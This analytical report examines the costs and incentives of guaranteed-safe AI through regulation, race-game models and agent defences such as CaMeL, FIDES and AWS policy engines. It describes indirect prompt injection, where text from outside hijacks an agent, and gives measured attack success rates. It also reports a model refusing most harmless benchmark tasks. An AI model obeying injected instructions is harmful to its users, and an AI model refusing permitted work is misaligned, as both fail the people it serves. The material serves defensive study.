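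On 12 September 2008 a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, while its driver was texting, and hit a freight train. The crash killed 25 people and injured 135. Investigators named the lack of positive train control, a system that would have stopped the train, as a contributing cause (*Positive train control controversy*). Within weeks Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act, which required positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carry passengers or the most toxic chemicals.

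The official analysis for the final rule, which GAO's *Department of Transportation, Federal Railroad Administration* (2010) dates to January 2010, put the cost over 20 years at about $9.5 billion and the safety benefits at about $440 million, or more than $21 of cost for every $1 of benefit. The Chlorine Institute, a trade body, commissioned a study which concluded that the rule "vastly understates" the benefits, as Progressive Railroading (2010) reported. The institute had an interest in that conclusion because it feared that railways would pass the cost on to companies that ship chlorine. Even if the benefits were ten times the official estimate, the costs would still have been about twice as large.

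Many railways could not meet the deadline, and Congress extended it. They finished at the end of 2020, 12 years after the law passed. The mandate achieved what 15 years of voluntary effort had not. This is good evidence that the law can make firms adopt a technology they would otherwise refuse, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to refuse.

Railway regulators in both countries could estimate the benefit of train protection from decades of accident records. Nobody has a comparable record for AI controllers on power grids, so an AI regulator's cost-benefit analysis would rest largely on assumptions about Δp, the reduction in risk.

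### What AI rules ask for

AI rules in late 2026 mostly require documented processes, tests and audits. A formal guarantee could help a developer comply with some of these rules, but ordinary testing would usually be enough.

The EU AI Act is the broadest binding law. It classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in electricity supply, so it could well cover the grid controller. The developer must run a risk-management process, test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. A proven bound on blackouts would be excellent evidence for this, but developers can also use test results. For this category, they can assess their own compliance without an outside body. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated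 products, as the *National Law Review* reported. The Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models require evaluations, including adversarial testing, but not proof.

Two California bills, as drafted in 2025, relied on private assessors. SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Developers would therefore gain by producing whatever evidence the certifiers accepted. If tests were enough, a developer that passed them would face less legal risk, so its s would fall and it would have less reason to pay for a guarantee. AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct, but it left open what an audit must find.

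In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that is voluntary and has no legal force. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It does not include a requirement for a formal guarantee.

Gilman reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model three days after launch because of its hacking abilities, and lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. Russell told him that the White House had begun to discuss a system like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. That would put the burden of proof on developers, though if it closely followed the FDA's approach, they would have to run the AI equivalent of clinical trials.

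### Aviation and machine learning

Aviation comes closest to rewarding a guarantee. By convention, a failure that would destroy an airliner must have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. No test programme could fly enough hours to show that, so manufacturers have to argue from the design. But even here, the limit doesn't apply directly to software. Certifiers instead ask for a development process that is stricter when a software failure would be worse. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main software standard, allows manufacturers to replace some tests with formal proof but doesn't require it.

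The European Union Aviation Safety Agency extended this approach to machine learning in a 2024 concept paper. The agency asks developers to document and check their data, training and testing, and treats formal methods as one possible source of evidence. The guidance covers AI that assists or works alongside people. It excludes systems that keep learning in service and defers AI that acts alone, for which a guarantee would be most valuable.

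Aviation regulators give manufacturers a practical reason to use formal methods by letting them replace other required work. The CompCert compiler could pay for itself this way. Other regulators could do the same at little cost, for instance by accepting a proof about a grid controller's checker in place of months of simulated faults.

### What insurers do

Insurers have responded to AI partly by declining to cover it. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An exclusion leaves the loss with the firm that uses AI, which might make the firm more careful. But if the exclusion applies equally to verified and unverified systems, the firm doesn't gain coverage by choosing a verified one.

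Some newer insurers offer cover only to customers that meet safety conditions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, ties its policies to a standard, AIUC-1, which requires audits and repeated technical testing. This is evidence that insurers will set safety conditions without a law. But these conditions are for ordinary AI, and a customer that meets them through testing doesn't need a proof of safety.

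An insurer would have reason to offer a discount for a guarantee if it could trust the world model behind it. To trust the model, the insurer would need either its own experts to examine it or claims data showing that verified controllers fail less often. That data cannot exist until many firms have adopted verified controllers.

### Mandates that come too early

Russell himself provides much of the best argument against an early mandate. He told the Senate in 2023 that nobody understood the technology well enough to require AI to follow a template with reasonably assured safety, as regulators can for standard nuclear power designs. He also noted that proof-carrying code, the idea behind the proof-checking chip, dated from the 1990s and had not been widely adopted. In Sinha's interview, *AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct*, he says that even prohibiting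 obviously unacceptable behaviours is very difficult in practice, because nobody understands how these systems work.

A comment on the discussion site LessWrong, *Can you say more about what part of this relates to a ban on AI development?*, concludes that a duty to prove safety would amount to a full ban if enforced literally, since no one knows what such a proof would look like. Russell would probably accept this for the most dangerous systems. He argues that his rules would push developers into the research that makes proof possible, and Tegmark and Omohundro say that drug approval had this effect on clinical trials. That seems plausible where a method nearly exists. Firms could meet rules on memory safety or message checking, but a rule demanding proof that a chatbot will never defame anyone would first need a formal definition of defamation.

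A mandate can also lock in a method before it is mature. By 2018 a more capable form of train control was available. It would have increased capacity and saved fuel as well as improving safety, but no US railway was installing it, because of the extra cost and the difficulty of meeting the legal deadline (Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018)). An AI law that named today's verification tools might similarly leave firms maintaining them after better ones appeared.

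A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues for outcome-based rules and continuous evaluation, on the grounds that AI systems keep changing and that their behaviour in use matters most. Outcome-based rules could help guaranteed-safe AI more than the commentary implies. Suppose a regulator required a yearly blackout risk below one in a thousand and let operators choose how to show it. An operator relying on operating experience alone would need about 3,000 controller-years without a blackout to show this with 95 per cent confidence. Simulations could shorten the wait, but they need a model of the grid, which someone has to justify. A strict limit would therefore favour guarantees without requiring any particular method, provided the regulator refused weaker evidence.

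### Auditors who accept paperwork

Regulators might accept a proof that guarantees little. An auditor, like a buyer, can easily check a proof certificate but has to use judgement to assess the world model and the specification. A developer under a mandate has an incentive to write a specification that is easy to satisfy, or a world model that leaves out awkward conditions. Private certifiers who compete for customers have some incentive to let this pass. Tegmark and Omohundro also worry about regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the agencies that are supposed to police them.

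The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this can happen in a field with strict safety rules. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor caused automatic software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's employees. The safety analysis may have been logically valid, but its assumption about pilots was wrong. A grid operator's model could be similarly wrong about, for example, how quickly engineers respond to an alarm, and a proof based on that model would still pass its check.

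## How much danger developers must see before they accept a slower design

Developers would give up ordinary AI without a mandate if they thought it was dangerous enough. But a developer that gives it up alone may lose the whole market to a rival. Dalrymple models this choice as a simple game in an appendix to his 2024 thesis. His assumptions are enough to calculate how dangerous ordinary AI must look before a developer accepts the slower design.

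### The game

Two identical players, which could be companies or countries, each choose between a guaranteed design and an ordinary one ("safe" and "mainstream" in the thesis). One player then wins the race to powerful AI, and the winner's design determines the risk of an accident, meaning a catastrophe that is equally bad for both players. An accident counts as 0, and winning with an ordinary system that causes no accident counts as 1.

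Dalrymple assumes the following:

- A guaranteed design keeps a share α of the value of an ordinary one. In his main case α is about 66 per cent.
- If an ordinary design wins, the loser keeps 10 per cent of the value. If a guaranteed design wins, the loser gets at least 99 per cent of what the winner gets, because he expects such systems to serve several parties.
- The probability of an accident is 0.6 per cent with a guaranteed design and 50 per cent with an ordinary one. These figures cover the whole race, not a single year.
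- Players who choose the same design are equally likely to win. A player who chooses the guaranteed design alone has a 5 per cent chance.

α is as high as 66 per cent because the loss from using guaranteed AI is temporary. In the main case, guaranteed AI yields only 16.9 per cent of the returns of ordinary AI for ten years, after which the danger has passed and the restriction ends. At a discount rate of 5.33 per cent, the first ten years make up about 40.5 per cent of the total value and later years the other 59.5 per cent, so α = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 0.663.

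The four payoffs then follow:

1. **Both choose guaranteed.** There is a 99.4 per cent chance of no accident, and the average of the winner's and loser's shares is 0.995α. The payoff is 0.994 × 0.995 × 0.663 = 0.66.
2. **Both choose ordinary.** Half the time there is an accident. Otherwise each player has an even chance of getting 1 or 0.10. The payoff is 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.28.
3. **Ordinary against guaranteed.** The player with the ordinary design wins 95 per cent of the time and avoids an accident in half of those cases, which is worth 0.475. Its share when the guaranteed design wins adds 0.033, for a total of 0.51.
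4. **Guaranteed against ordinary.** The small chance of winning is worth 0.033, and the loser's share of an ordinary system that causes no accident is worth 0.048. The total is 0.08.

| Own choice | Rival chooses guaranteed | Rival chooses ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either could catch a hare alone. Each player does best by matching the rival's choice. Matching a guaranteed design yields 0.66 rather than 0.51, and matching an ordinary design yields 0.28 rather than 0.08. So there are two stable outcomes. Both players prefer the one in which they both use guaranteed designs, but a player who switches to a guaranteed design alone gets the worst payoff in the table.

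Trust between rivals matters even when everyone agrees that ordinary AI is extremely dangerous. With these payoffs, a player should choose the guaranteed design only if it thinks its rival is at least 57 per cent likely to choose it too.

### What happens when ordinary AI looks safer

Dalrymple calls the 50 per cent risk of an accident "minimally confident", meaning that an even split is the least committal view of a yes-or-no question. The figure isn't estimated from evidence, and a developer whose models have passed months of tests will probably believe the risk is much lower.

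Here, q is the believed probability of an accident with an ordinary design. The thesis graphs how the game changes with q, but at a different discount rate from the one used here. The thresholds below don't appear in the thesis. They are calculated from its assumptions, and readers can recheck them using the two conditions given here.

Against a rival with a guaranteed design, it pays to choose the same when

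0.989α ≥ 0.95(1 − q) + 0.049α, which simplifies to α ≥ 1.011(1 − q).

Against a rival with an ordinary design, choosing the guaranteed one pays when

0.0497α + 0.095(1 − q) ≥ 0.55(1 − q), which simplifies to α ≥ 9.15(1 − q).

With α at 66 per cent, q must be above about 93 per cent for the guaranteed design to be the best choice whatever the rival does. Between 34 and 93 per cent the game is a stag hunt. Below about 34 per cent it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better with the ordinary design whatever the rival does, though both would be better off if both chose guaranteed designs. At a q of 5 per cent, for example, a player whose rival keeps to an agreement gets 0.66 by keeping to it too and 0.94 by breaking it, but if both break it they get 0.52 each.

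A cheaper guaranteed design could remain viable at a lower q. The table gives the minimum the design must deliver for an agreement between the two players to be stable. The last column still assumes that the restriction lasts ten years.

| Believed accident probability (q) | Share of total value it must keep (α) | Largest tolerable loss | Share of ordinary returns needed during the ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
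| 50% | 50.5% | 49.5% | None |
| 20% | 80.9% | 19.1% | 53% |
| 10% | 91.0% | 9.0% | 78% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.0% | 90% |
| 2% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 98% |
| 1% | More than 100% | No loss is tolerable | Not possible |

The tolerable loss is roughly q minus one percentage point. It is close to q because giving up 5 per cent of the value for certain is about as bad as a 5 per cent chance of losing all of it. The one-point reduction comes from the accidents that guaranteed designs still cause and the small difference between winning and losing with one.

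The safer ordinary AI seems, therefore, the less output developers will give up for a guaranteed design. At a q of 50 per cent, the guaranteed design could produce nothing for ten years and the agreement would still hold. At 5 per cent, it would have to produce 90 per cent of what ordinary AI does, more than five times the 16.9 per cent in the thesis. A full architecture with its own world model, proofs and delays seems unlikely to produce that much soon.

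These beliefs could be badly wrong. If both developers believed the probability was 5 per cent when it was really 50 per cent, they would choose ordinary designs and expect a payoff of 0.52. Their true expected payoff would be 0.28, when they could have had 0.66.

### The assumption that guaranteed designs share their benefits

Oddly, even at very low risk, both players would still prefer that both use guaranteed designs. With q at zero, each player gets 0.66 if both use guaranteed designs and only 0.55 if both use ordinary ones. The difference comes from what the loser of the race keeps, not from accidents. The loser keeps 99 per cent when both designs are guaranteed and 10 per cent when both are ordinary.

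That assumption strongly affects the results. If the loser kept only 10 per cent whichever design won, each player would get 0.36 when both used guaranteed designs, and could get 0.48 by switching to an ordinary one. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma even at an accident risk of 50 per cent, and an agreement to use guaranteed designs would be stable only at a risk above about 62 per cent. Even if guaranteed designs cost nothing, the risk would have to be above 43 per cent, because each player would still want to win.

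A proof about a system's behaviour doesn't oblige its owner to share the profits, so the thesis's case for cooperation depends on a political arrangement as much as a technical one. Dalrymple intends the guaranteed systems to be multilateral, but someone would have to negotiate the terms, and the loser would have to trust that they would be kept.

### Impatience, delay and cheap parts

The discount rate matters almost as much. The thesis uses the US federal funds rate at the time of writing, and its graph uses a rate of 1 per cent, which economists sometimes apply to the distant future. At 1 per cent, ten lean years matter little compared with everything that follows, so α rises to about 92 per cent and the lower threshold falls from 34 to about 9 per cent. A company whose investors want 15 per cent a year would have an α of about 37 per cent and would need to see a risk of 63 per cent before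 accepting the slower design. A patient government might therefore accept a guaranteed design that a start-up would refuse, even if both agreed about the danger.

By contrast, the 5 per cent chance that a lone guaranteed player wins affects the upper threshold but has almost no effect on the lower one. If that chance were 25 per cent, the upper threshold would drop from 93 to 65 per cent. If the guaranteed design didn't reduce the chance of winning at all, both thresholds would be about 34 per cent and the stag hunt would disappear. Faster verification could therefore make going first much less dangerous, but it would not persuade a developer that thinks the risk is 5 per cent to accept a large loss of value.

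The game also leaves out partial adoption. A developer whose ordinary design seems safe enough could keep it and still gain by adding an inexpensive verified part. Suppose the part costs 1 per cent of the system's value and cuts the risk of an accident from 5 to 3 per cent. If it causes no delay, the developer is better off adding it, whatever its rival does, because 0.99 × 0.97 is more than 0.95.

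But in a race between two ordinary designs, even a small drop in the developer's chance of winning, from 50 per cent to about 49.4 per cent, would cancel the part's whole benefit. When winning is worth this much, a short delay matters more than a modest running cost. A part that fits an existing interface therefore has an advantage that a slightly cheaper architecture would not have.

### Different beliefs, outside harm and penalties

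Both players in the game have the same estimate of the danger, q. If one instead put it at 50 per cent and the other at 5 per cent, the less worried player would choose the ordinary design. The more worried player could foresee this, and would get a payoff of 0.28 by also choosing the ordinary design but only 0.08 by holding back. A voluntary agreement therefore works only if even the least worried important developer sees enough danger, so an industry average could be misleading.

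In the game, the accident also destroys everything the developer hoped to gain. If it destroyed only a fifth of that gain, and other people bore the rest of the harm, as they do in a blackout, the tolerable loss at a q of 5 per cent would fall from 4 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

A regulator could make an agreement stable without changing anyone's beliefs. At a q of 5 per cent and the thesis's α, breaking the agreement is worth 0.28 more than keeping it, so the expected penalty would have to exceed 0.28, which is more than a quarter of the full value of winning the race. If the regulator caught only half of the offenders, the penalty itself would have to be more than half of that value. Ordinary fines are unlikely to be that large, but refusing permission to deploy might be a large enough penalty.

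Real races also have more than two players. If five rivals were each 90 per cent likely to keep an agreement, and decided independently, there would be only a 59 per cent chance that all five kept it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, models many firms racing to develop artificial general intelligence. In the model, when there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them.

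*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied pairs of people who competed in a laboratory race and chose between safe and unsafe development. It found that falling behind led people to take risks. The participants had far less at stake than a company does, but the result suggests that a developer in second place may need to see more danger than the leader before it slows down.

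The game could also be too pessimistic. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can cause premature deployment, but that firms may also wait to learn from their rivals' experience. A firm that can copy the winner cheaply keeps more than 10 per cent when it loses, so it has less to fear from a slower design.

### Races in which everyone knows the danger

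*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams building AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's s is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

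If n teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity (e = 1) and a μ of 1, the probability of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5 instead, they take full precautions and the probability of disaster falls to zero.

These teams know exactly how much danger they add by cutting corners and do it anyway, so better evidence about accidents would not change their behaviour. The belief threshold in the thesis therefore looks incomplete, since rivals who stand to lose a great deal may accept a risk they fully understand. In this model's terms, the players in the thesis have an enmity of 0.9 when an ordinary design wins and 0.01 when a guaranteed one does, which again shows how much depends on sharing.

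More information can even increase the risk. When the two teams with full enmity learn their own capabilities, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues find that the risk is always lowest when no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities. But the teams in their model choose only once, so they cannot use knowledge about a rival to enforce an agreement.

That possibility is central to a newer model. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Getting ahead of safety exposes both firms to a disaster that ends their profits. The results have the same overall pattern as the game in the thesis:

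- When the danger is low, the firms race.
- When it is intermediate, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both stable.
- When it is high, keeping pace is stable and unrestrained racing is not.

In the intermediate range, a developer does worse by slowing down if its rival doesn't. In one example, a leader that waits for its rival to catch up, while the rival keeps racing, earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced too. This small loss is enough to make the leader race.

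When the danger is in the intermediate range, firms that meet repeatedly can escape the prisoner's dilemma, because the threat of a future race can deter both from cheating. This threat doesn't help when the danger is low, because the two firms then earn more if both race than if both accept the slower design. The thesis gives its players a reason to cooperate at low risk only by assuming that the benefits of guaranteed designs are shared.

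Secrecy makes cooperation harder. Fudenberg and Koh show that the longer a firm can hide its internal models, the bigger the lead it can build before anyone responds. Dalrymple wanted open tools that would let rivals check the proof certificates of each other's systems. These tools would help with deployed systems, but a certificate for one system cannot show that its owner isn't training another in secret.

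Better monitoring does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider firms that suspect their rival might never stop. If firms trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop.

### When cheaper safety leads to more risk

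Making guarantees easier to provide should help an agreement in the thesis's game, because it raises α. Other models allow developers to use what they save for something else. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) reports that breakthroughs in safety do not always lead to safer systems, because competition strengthens the risk compensation that Guest and colleagues describe for a single developer.

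Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains how competition can cancel out the entire safety gain from a breakthrough. The breakthrough makes a system of any given performance safer. Developers can then increase performance without taking on more risk than before, and each fears that its rivals will do so.

The exception is a developer that already builds the most capable system it can. When safety becomes easier to achieve, this developer cannot use the gain to increase performance, so its systems become safer. Small improvements in safety are therefore most likely to help where developers are least cautious, and only very large improvements are sure to help in all cases. Modeling Cooperation says that total risk could even rise, but only under restrictive assumptions that are unlikely to hold in practice.

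A guarantee with a fixed limit on harm would be less vulnerable to this than ordinary safety work is. A developer would still have to prove that a more capable grid controller met the same one-in-a-thousand limit. But the limit applies to one system and one specification. If proofs were easy to produce, a developer could deploy more controllers or move into riskier tasks, and the total risk could rise even though every proof was sound.

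Subsidies can backfire for similar reasons. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competing developers that divide their computing power between performance and safety, and safety can become harder to achieve as performance grows. In this model, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster as unlikely as desired, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. But subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more cautious than the others often makes the outcome less safe. A government that tried to support guaranteed-safe AI with a modest grant to a slightly more careful company could therefore make AI less safe.

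Jensen and colleagues also allow for a safety tax of zero or less. They suggest this could happen with self-driving cars, because customers are unlikely to buy one that isn't both capable and safe. A developer in such a market wouldn't need to see much danger to choose the safer design, since it would also be the one that sold.

### What to measure

The most useful measurement would be α. Two teams with similar resources could build a guaranteed system and an ordinary one for the same job, and someone could compare the two systems' value to users, taking the months of delay into account. The 16.9 per cent in the thesis is one point in a model, and nobody has measured α for a full architecture. If α were 90 per cent, an agreement could hold even if the players believed the risk, q, was only about 5 per cent. If α were 50 per cent, they would have to believe the risk was about 21 per cent.

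The same trial would show how much slower guaranteed development is. The effect of that delay on the chance of winning would be harder to estimate, but past launches could show how much business AI companies lose when a rival releases a comparable model a few months earlier.

Researchers would also need to know what value of q each leading developer believes, because the least worried one can break an agreement. Public statements are poor evidence of these beliefs, and what a company gives up is better evidence. If a developer accepts a costly delay because of a danger, and not also to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity, it must believe the risk is at least large enough to justify the delay.

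Some of the inputs, such as the loser's share of the benefits and the time it takes to detect cheating, would have to be agreed on rather than measured. A draft treaty or contract that fixed both would be better evidence about them than any survey. Without one, even good estimates of α and q would not show whether the players were in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

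## What guarantees cost around AI agents and automated driving, and who uses them

Nobody has measured how much of an AI system's value would remain under a full guaranteed architecture. The closest measurements are of smaller guarantees around AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email, databases and web browsers. Researchers give the same model the same tasks with and without a checked layer, and count how many it completes each way.

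These layers address a weakness that all agents share. An agent reads emails, documents and web pages written by strangers, and it can mistake instructions in that text for instructions from its user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Developers train models to resist it and filter what the models read, but these methods depend on learned behaviour and offer no hard guarantee. Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL in 2025 to provide one.

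### How CaMeL works

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain the design and test it on recent models. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes of a meeting and email a summary to a colleague. CaMeL handles the request like this:

1. **A trusted plan.** A planning model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and emails the summary to the colleague.
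2. **Isolated reading.** A separate model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no access to tools, so it cannot send anything to anyone, whatever the notes contain.
3. **Tracked data.** The software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may see it. The summary inherits these labels from the notes.
4. **Permission checks.** Before each use of a tool, the software compares the labels with a policy. It might refuse to email private notes to someone who has no right to read them.

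This guarantee is called control-flow integrity. Text from outside can influence which branch of the plan the agent follows, but it cannot add a step to the plan. This is a checked layer in the sense used for the grid controller, and its very small world model covers only how data moves between the program and its tools. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the summary is accurate.

### The cost in completed tasks

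Peters-Gill and colleagues used two sets of tasks. AssetOpsBench contains industrial maintenance work that a coordinating agent divides among four specialist agents, and the researchers kept the 112 tasks that could be completed as written. MultiAgentDojo, which they built from an existing benchmark, contains 97 office, banking and travel tasks. These runs included no attacks on the agents.

| Model | Industrial tasks, without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Office tasks, without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
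|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

GPT-5.5 kept about 94 per cent of its performance on the industrial tasks, and with only 112 tasks, the loss could be due to chance. It kept about 85 per cent on the office tasks, while the older GPT-4.1 kept less than half. Fable 5's office scores are low partly because it often refused harmless tasks. The researchers counted refusals on 52 of the 97 office tasks. On the other 45, its score fell from 91.1 to 84.4 per cent.

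Most of the failures happened because the planning model has to fix its plan before it reads any data. If an ordinary agent opens a file and finds that it needs another, it can fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan allowed for that. The planning model also needs the format of each tool's output in advance, so somebody has to document it for every tool. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider this a modest, one-time job.

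They also see a trend towards smaller losses in more capable models, perhaps because better planners foresee more of what can happen. Fable 5's 21-point loss on the industrial tasks is an exception. If the trend holds, this drawback of the guarantee will shrink even if no one improves the guarantee itself.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports a much worse result for CaMeL. On the original 97 office tasks, an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 and the rival completed 59. None of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, so its guarantee held. The rival's developers had little reason to spend weeks getting the best out of CaMeL. On the other hand, one of Peters-Gill's co-authors helped design CaMeL and works for a company that sells this kind of protection. A typical business would probably get a result somewhere between these, depending heavily on the model and on how well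 the tools are documented.

### The cost in tokens

Language model providers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured token use on the office tasks with GPT-4o, an older model. For the median task, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an agent with no defence, the highest cost of any defence in the comparison. The paper's own alternative, which cleans up incoming text, used about half as many input tokens as the undefended agent, and the paper claims similar or better security for it in tests. It has no guarantee, so it is the kind of cheap, seemingly adequate competitor that sceptics predict.

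*SPIDES* (2026) gives more recent figures for a related design that tracks data in web-browsing agents. They suggest that the guarantee roughly doubles the cost, from an estimated $0.17 to $0.66 per task without protection to $0.37 to $1.42 with it, depending on the model. The estimates use list prices from September 2026 and leave out discounts for repeated text.

Suppose a completed task is worth $10 to a firm. Losing 5.4 tasks in every 100, as GPT-5.5 did on the industrial benchmark, costs 54 cents per task, and extra tokens might add another 50 cents. If one task in 10,000 would otherwise end in a successful attack, then under the adoption rule the layer is worth having when such an attack costs the firm more than $10,400. An agent that handles payroll or customer records could easily do that much damage, but one that books restaurants probably couldn't.

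### The benefit that a buyer can see

The firm also has to believe that attacks would succeed without the layer, and the newest models make this harder to believe. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attack tests on each model. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5 per cent against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5.

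A buyer who ran this benchmark on GPT-5.5 would see a loss of 5 to 13 percentage points in completed tasks and no gain in security. The researchers warn against concluding from this that there is no security benefit. The benchmark contains a fixed set of attacks, and in a large public competition, people who adapted their attacks to each model had some success against every leading model included. Even for the benchmark's fixed attacks, no successes in 949 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.4 per cent, at which an agent that met 1,000 hostile messages a day could fail four times a day.

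This may be the clearest measured example of AI models seeming safe enough without a guarantee. The newer models seem not to need it, although they would lose less performance to it than the older models, which needed it badly and lost a lot.

### Extending the guarantee

Most of CaMeL's 2026 successors try to extend it to settings the original did not cover, where the costs have often been higher.

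Many businesses now use several agents that pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the group, because material that one agent treats as untrusted can reach another as part of its instructions. They prove that, under mild assumptions, this can happen in any hierarchy of these agents where at least one tool returns untrusted data. But attacks were rare in practice, succeeding in 0.2 per cent of tests on average, compared with 12.9 per cent without CaMeL.

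The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, makes agents send instructions and data to each other through separate channels. It stopped every attack in the tests. Performance on the industrial tasks fell by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, though GPT-4.1's fell by 16. The current software can miss some indirect dependencies between values, so the code provides a weaker guarantee than the design does.

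Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are harder still to secure. A planning model that cannot see the screen has to prepare for every pop-up and login page that might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that plans for these tasks contained about 41 tool calls on average, against about 5 in the office benchmark. Roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran. The paper's system kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models, although it improved some small open-source models by up to 19 per cent. Reaching this performance took about as much engineering as building earlier computer-use agents.

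Another approach checks an agent's program before it runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, a system in which agents write in the programming language Scala and the ordinary Scala compiler rejects programs that could leak protected data. CaMeL, by contrast, needs its own software to run a restricted form of Python. TACIT's use of a standard compiler removes one obstacle to adoption, since verified parts have tended to spread when they fitted existing tools. But developers whose agents write Python would have to switch to Scala.

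### What has reached products

Microsoft has gone furthest in shipping this kind of guarantee. Its researchers described FIDES in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Like CaMeL, FIDES hides untrusted data from the planning model, but lets that model plan one action at a time, so the agent can adapt as it goes. Every piece of content carries labels for whether it is trusted and whether it is private, and the labels follow the content through each tool.

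In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) says most agents in use rely on either a defensive instruction to the model or a home-made list of permitted actions. Microsoft was promoting FIDES as an alternative, but if it is right, most businesses using agents had deployed them without a guarantee of this kind.

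Microsoft also has a commercial argument that doesn't depend on fear of attacks. Its *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* says that tracking data can reduce how often a person has to step in, and describes prototypes for the company's coding assistant. If labels can show that an action is harmless, the agent can go ahead without asking for approval, which saves the user time. In the adoption rule this saving belongs in b, and for many customers it may be worth more than the reduction in risk.

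Google used part of the idea in its Chrome browser agent, but without the guarantee. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks the agent's proposed actions. Google says this was "inspired partially" by CaMeL and by the earlier proposal to split planning from reading. But the planning model in Chrome still reads web content, and the critic is another language model whose judgement could be wrong. Google's choice fits the measured drawbacks of the guaranteed design well, because a browser agent has to handle pages that nobody anticipated, and planning in advance performs worst there. It also suggests that a verified design may not spread intact, since a company can copy the part that seems useful and drop the part that made it provable.

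### Rules about which tools an agent may use

Policy engines provide a narrower guarantee and cost far less. They control which actions an agent may take, but not its reasoning. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells one called Policy as part of AgentCore, its platform for running agents.

Suppose a company wants to stop its AI purchasing agent from approving any order above $5,000. An employee writes this rule in Cedar, Amazon's policy language, or describes it in English for software to translate. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway outside the agent's code then intercepts every request to use a tool and checks it against the rules. The gateway blocks a $6,000 order no matter how persuasively the agent argues for it.

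Amazon's engineers have proved properties of a mathematical model of Cedar's logic, for example that a prohibition always overrides a permission. They test the working code against the model, much as they did with the verified authorisation engine in Amazon's own cloud. These proofs show that the engine applies the rules correctly. The customer still has to check whether $5,000 is the right limit and whether the English sentence was translated into the right Cedar rule.

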